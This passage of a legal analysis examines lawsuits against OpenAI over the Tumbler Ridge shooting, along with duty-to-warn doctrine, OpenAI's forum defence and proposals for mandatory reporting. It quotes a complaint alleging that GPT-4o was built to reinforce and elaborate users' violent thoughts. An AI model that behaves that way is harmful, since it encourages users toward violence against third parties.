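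Lior's other example is a lawsuit against Google over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, who killed himself after what his father describes as a romantic relationship with the chatbot Gemini. The father alleges that the account was flagged for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks and that Google never restricted it, whereas OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar. If flags alone created a duty, Google's position would be worse than OpenAI's, even though there was no outside victim to warn. Lior suggests that users could name an emergency contact for cases like Gavalas's.

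She takes the objections seriously. Trained therapists are poor at predicting violence, and content reviewers have less training and less information. A chatbot company also has millions of users, far more than a therapist has patients, and many of them talk about violence, so false alarms would be common. In many conversations, it would also be unclear whom the company was supposed to protect.

A duty to report could encourage over-reporting, as critics of a reporting law fear. It could also lead a company to stop monitoring its users' conversations, because a company that never reads them can say it did not know of any danger. Lior expects courts to reject that defense when a company deliberately avoided knowing, since the dangers are now well known. That is plausible for a company that switches off its monitoring after being sued, but less clear for one that builds a private chatbot from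 the start and can point to benefits for its users.

A duty limited to flagged conversations also lets the company control its own liability, since it decides what the software flags. It could reduce its legal risk by setting a higher threshold for flagging, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

### The claims in the lawsuits

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in the federal court in San Francisco on 29 April 2026. *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that they accuse the company of failing to report Van Rootselaar and of selling a defective chatbot. The complaint for Maya Gebala alleges that GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, "was built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". Thirty more people who were at the school sued on 2 September. MLex's *OpenAI puts image over safety, new lawsuits contend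 in Canadian mass shooting* (2026) quotes their complaints, which allege that the company's leaders "knew what silence meant for the citizens of Tumbler Ridge".

In July, British Columbia retained lawyers in the province and in California as it prepared its own case, Ali reported in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. In early September, Eby said OpenAI had walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province and the local school board sued on 21 September. That day the attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

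In *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge*, the technology analyst Parminder Kumar Sharma (2026) reviews the province's 39-page complaint, which he counts as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court. Its eight claims match, word for word, the first eight in the complaint that Shannda Aviugana-Durand's family filed in April. The repetition shows that the plaintiffs share a legal strategy but adds no evidence. The province wants to recover public money, including the costs of policing, health care and a new school, and has not named a sum.

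British Columbia's lawsuit relies on California common law, specifically the rules that judges have developed case by case since *Tarasoff*. Its earlier suits to recover public costs from tobacco and opioid companies relied on laws written for that purpose.

The claim most relevant to the threshold is negligent failure to warn law enforcement, which rests on the allegation that OpenAI's leaders overruled reviewers who wanted to tell the RCMP. If the court finds that OpenAI had a duty to warn, the company could not win simply by showing that it followed its own threshold. A jury would ask what a reasonable company would have done, and could decide that the threshold was too strict. The plaintiffs would also have to prove that a warning would have prevented the attack, which is uncertain from the published evidence.

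The plaintiffs' negligent undertaking claim does not require a special relationship. Someone who voluntarily takes on a task to protect other people can be liable for doing it carelessly. The plaintiffs say OpenAI took on such a task by publicly undertaking to detect threats and refer them. American courts generally also require that the carelessness made the danger worse, that the defendant had taken over someone else's duty to the victims, or that somebody relied on the undertaking and was harmed as a result.

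Reliance looks difficult to prove for June 2025, because OpenAI seems to have first told the public about referrals for violence in August, so the RCMP could hardly have been less vigilant in June because it expected them. The claim may be stronger for the second account, which Van Rootselaar was using after the August announcement. The plaintiffs could also argue that the ban made things worse because she learned from it to hide what she meant, but they would need the chat logs to show this.

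If a company can be sued under this claim for carelessly doing something it promised to do, its safest course is to promise very little. OpenAI now says more about its referrals than it did in 2025, and a ruling against it on this ground could discourage other companies from saying more about theirs.

The plaintiffs also allege negligent entrustment, because Van Rootselaar regained access to ChatGPT after the ban. This claim is normally used against someone who lends a car to a dangerous driver, and it would make OpenAI responsible for letting her back in, whether or not it should have called the police. The aiding and abetting claim is much harder to prove, because the plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI actually knew what she was going to do.

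### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI first responded to the original seven suits by asking the California court on 2 September to dismiss them, arguing that British Columbia would be a better forum, according to an edit to NPR's story recorded by Stealth Edit Watch, a site that tracks changes to news articles. *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026) reports that the company's lawyers say any legal action over the deaths and injuries belongs in the province.

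The company is relying on a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*, which lets an American court dismiss a case it has the power to hear if a court in another country is clearly more suitable. Judges consider where the witnesses and evidence are, which country has the greater interest in the dispute and whether the foreign court could provide a real remedy. They also give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court than to a local plaintiff's.

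OpenAI can reasonably argue that the shooting itself is a matter for British Columbia, because the victims, police, doctors and gun records are there. But the plaintiffs' main complaint is about a decision that OpenAI, a San Francisco company, made about its own rules, and the people and internal messages that could explain that decision are probably in California. The province itself has also chosen to sue in California, which weakens OpenAI's argument.

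The choice of court could affect the outcome. A judge in British Columbia could consider *Tarasoff* but would not have to follow it, and would have to decide under Canadian law whether an AI company owes a duty to people its users might hurt. Canadian courts also cap compensation for pain and suffering. A dismissal would force the families to start again in Canada, perhaps with less money at stake and less pressure on OpenAI to settle.

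OpenAI also denied having a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" in a motion whose less redacted version became public on 7 December, according to Bot Mutiny. It described that duty as arising when a patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person". OpenAI can therefore argue that *Tarasoff* does not apply because it is not a therapist, and that under *Thompson* even a therapist might not have had to report a threat against a crowd. IT之家 reports that OpenAI also rejects legal responsibility for what its users do.

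OpenAI also made much the same argument in its motion to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The claim that it could not have known is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI staff had read some of the conversations and discussed calling the police.

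Altman's apology is consistent with the legal defence, because a company can regret not doing something that the law did not require. But the apology and O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the same account today make it harder for the company to argue that a referral would have been unreasonable. A jury might not hear about the revised criterion, because American courts often exclude later safety improvements as proof of negligence, partly to avoid discouraging companies from making them.

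Corley has not yet ruled on the forum or on the duty. Her December decision was about what to keep sealed. According to The Canadian Press, she found that OpenAI and Altman had not given specific, compelling reasons to keep the conversations sealed, and called their reference to British Columbia's privacy law "vague". The decision made public the amended complaints and most of the plaintiffs' arguments about the forum. The complete chat logs, which the province attached to its complaint, stay sealed for now while the two sides negotiate over what to hide. Those logs could show whether Van Rootselaar ever threatened anyone identifiable, which may matter more to the question of duty than the two sides' statements so far.

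### Who should set the threshold

Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, wants legislators to take the decision away from companies by making reporting mandatory. He told Brumfiel that Tumbler Ridge shows the "moral hazard" of leaving authority over safety with a company like OpenAI. Moral hazard arises when the people who make a decision do not bear all of its consequences. OpenAI risks angry customers and bad publicity if it refers a user to police, but victims bear most of the harm if it stays silent and the user attacks someone.

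This is a good argument for outside rules even if nobody at OpenAI acted in bad faith. It doesn't depend on Marple's personal judgement that the company's behaviour came from "incompetence and greed".

Lawsuits can shift some of the cost back to the company. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, told Brumfiel that without strong regulation, civil claims are "a bulwark" against reckless AI companies. But a court sets the standard only after someone has died, when the outcome is known. A statute could specify in advance what reviewers must report. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, distrusts both approaches. He told Brumfiel that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear, that strict rules could make chatbots less useful to people who need them, and that the suits are really an attempt to regulate speech.

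Not all of the Canadian proposals would require a company to call the police. As Neilson describes it, Bill C-34 would require a company to direct users to a crisis service if they express an intention to do harm. That requirement does not mention imminence, but the bill lets the company set its own threshold for going to the police. Niki Sharma has written to federal ministers proposing changes to the Criminal Code that would "ensure a pathway to human accountability for AI's actions", according to P.K. Sharma. The phrase does not specify when a company would have to report someone.

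American law already has a reporting duty that legislators could copy. Online companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about, but they do not have to search for it. They also *may* report signs that such an offence is "planned or imminent". The "or" means they can report a plan that has no date. A similar law on violence could require referrals in the clearest cases and protect companies that choose to make them in others. One weakness, which Lior's proposal shares, is that a company that did not look would have nothing to report.

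In Canada, a reporting law would also remove the uncertainty about PIPEDA, which permits any disclosure that is "required by law", but it would raise a constitutional question. Section 8 of the Charter protects people against unreasonable searches by the state. Lee thinks there is a strong argument that section 8 covers chatbot conversations, though she knows of no Canadian appeal court that has decided this. When OpenAI chooses to report a user, it can say that it acted as a private company. If Parliament ordered it to hand over conversations without a judge's approval, users would have a better argument that the company was searching them on the government's behalf.
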